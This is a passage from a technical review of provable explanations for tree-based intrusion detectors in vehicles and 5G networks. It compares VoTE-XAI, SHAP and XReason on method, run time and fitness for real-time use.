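The flow sequence number was important under both methods. It had the highest average SHAP values on 5G-NIDD and appeared in nearly all of the minimal explanations. If this number reflects the order of recording, the detector may have used it to learn when each attack took place, a shortcut similar to the odometer in the Hyundai recordings. A proof can confirm that a detector relies on a shortcut even when the shortcut is a bad reason for an alarm.

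### How VoTE-XAI checks a set

VoTE-XAI runs the deletion filter described above. For each check, it has to prove that the verdict stays the same for all values of the released features. Trying every combination would take too long, so it calculates with ranges:

1. It gives each released feature its full range of values and finds the lowest and highest output that each tree could then produce.
2. It adds up the lowest outputs and the highest outputs of all the trees.
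3. If the whole range of totals is on the alarm side of the threshold, the set guarantees the alarm. If the whole range is on the other side, the set fails.
4. If the range crosses the threshold, VoTE-XAI picks a tree, splits the inputs according to its leaves and repeats the calculation for each part.

Törnblom and colleagues illustrate this with three small trees that classify Android apps, where a total above 0 means malware. With two permissions released, the total could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, which is inconclusive. They then split the apps by one of the released permissions. The total is always above 0 for apps with that permission, but could still fall on either side of 0 for the rest. After a second split, they find an app with a total of about −0.5, so the other four permissions do not guarantee the verdict.

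The released features take every value in their range, including combinations that never occur, so provable explanations are open to the same objection as SHAP's queries in the previous section. Detectors A and B from that section differ only on an impossible two-byte message with an eighth byte of 255. Yet for the forged frame, detector A's explanation needs both the length and the last byte, while detector B's needs only the last byte. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that solvers can include rules about valid inputs. With the rule that bytes beyond the stated length are zero, both explanations contain only the last byte.

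A proof also depends on a correct translation of the detector. When Törnblom and colleagues tested an older version of XReason, two of its explanations were wrong, probably because it treated the detector's rounded numbers as exact.

### How the cost grows with the model

Törnblom and colleagues measured the time on 21 standard datasets, none of them vehicle traffic, with detectors of 50 XGBoost trees. They used one core of a desktop processor. Dividing the total times by the 3,665 predictions gives these averages:

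| Maximum tree depth | VoTE-XAI | MaxSAT solver in XReason |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 16 ms | 2.6 s |
| 6–8 | 22 ms | 55 s |

Deeper trees hardly slowed VoTE-XAI, but made the MaxSAT solver about 21 times slower. For one dataset with 11 classes, VoTE-XAI took 0.13 seconds on average but up to 1.39 seconds. Three of the four slowest datasets had 10 or 11 classes, so a detector that identifies the type of attack may take longer to explain than one that only separates attacks from normal traffic.

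Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani write that the time needed to compute logic-based explanations grows only polynomially with model size. This is true of a single decision tree but not of tree ensembles in general. According to *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021), no algorithm can find minimal explanations for random forests in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) lists run times of 0.08 to 15.7 seconds for such explanations of random forests on seven datasets.

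Finding the smallest explanation, or listing all minimal ones, takes much longer. VoTE-XAI took about 19 seconds on average to find a minimum explanation, on a different computer. On the 5G data, listing all minimal explanations for one alarm took 0.5 to 9 seconds for 5G-NIDD and 0.6 to 1.8 seconds for PFCP. For MSA, which has 478 features, a single attack class took about 17 hours on average, which is practical only for forensic analysis.

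### Would this fit in a vehicle?

VoTE-XAI took 1 to 2 ms to explain a 5G alarm, which would fit within the 10 ms available for an automatic response. Only two to four new messages would arrive on the Hyundai bus in those 1 to 2 ms. SHAP took 30 to 34 ms, which would be too slow for an automatic response, though a driver or operator would not notice the delay. These times come from a virtual machine running on a laptop processor, and a vehicle's computer would probably be slower.

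SHAP may not be 15 to 30 times slower than VoTE-XAI. A single SHAP explanation of a larger XGBoost detector took only 3.3 ms on Tolay's laptop. SHAP also took almost the same time on all three 5G datasets, which suggests that fixed software overhead accounts for much of that time.

An automatic response depends on the slowest case rather than the average, and VoTE-XAI occasionally takes over a second. However, the deletion filter keeps the set sufficient after every completed check, so the vehicle could stop at a deadline and use an explanation that is valid but longer than necessary.

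Among the vehicle detectors described earlier, boosted-tree models are the best candidates for this check. VoTE-XAI handles XGBoost, which Dresch and colleagues trained on 688 Hyundai signals. XReason+ handles LightGBM, which Lee and Rew used with eight data bytes, but its MaxSAT solver may take seconds or longer. Random forests need other solvers.

Provable explanations are much harder to compute for neural networks. Törnblom and colleagues cite earlier work that explained small networks with general-purpose solvers, but this became significantly slower as the number of inputs grew. X-CANIDS, with 16,050 inputs and 1.13 million parameters, is too large for provable explanations at present, as are the other large recurrent and convolutional detectors. The KD-XVAE student might be small enough, but a proof about its 32 latent dimensions would not identify any CAN field.

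A provable explanation could also serve as a blocking rule. Unlike the rules that Galwaduge and Samarabandu derived from counterfactuals, it would never block a message that the detector accepts. But it would match only messages with the same values, so an attacker could avoid it by changing one value. It would also repeat the detector's mistakes, because a solver can prove the reason for a false alarm too.
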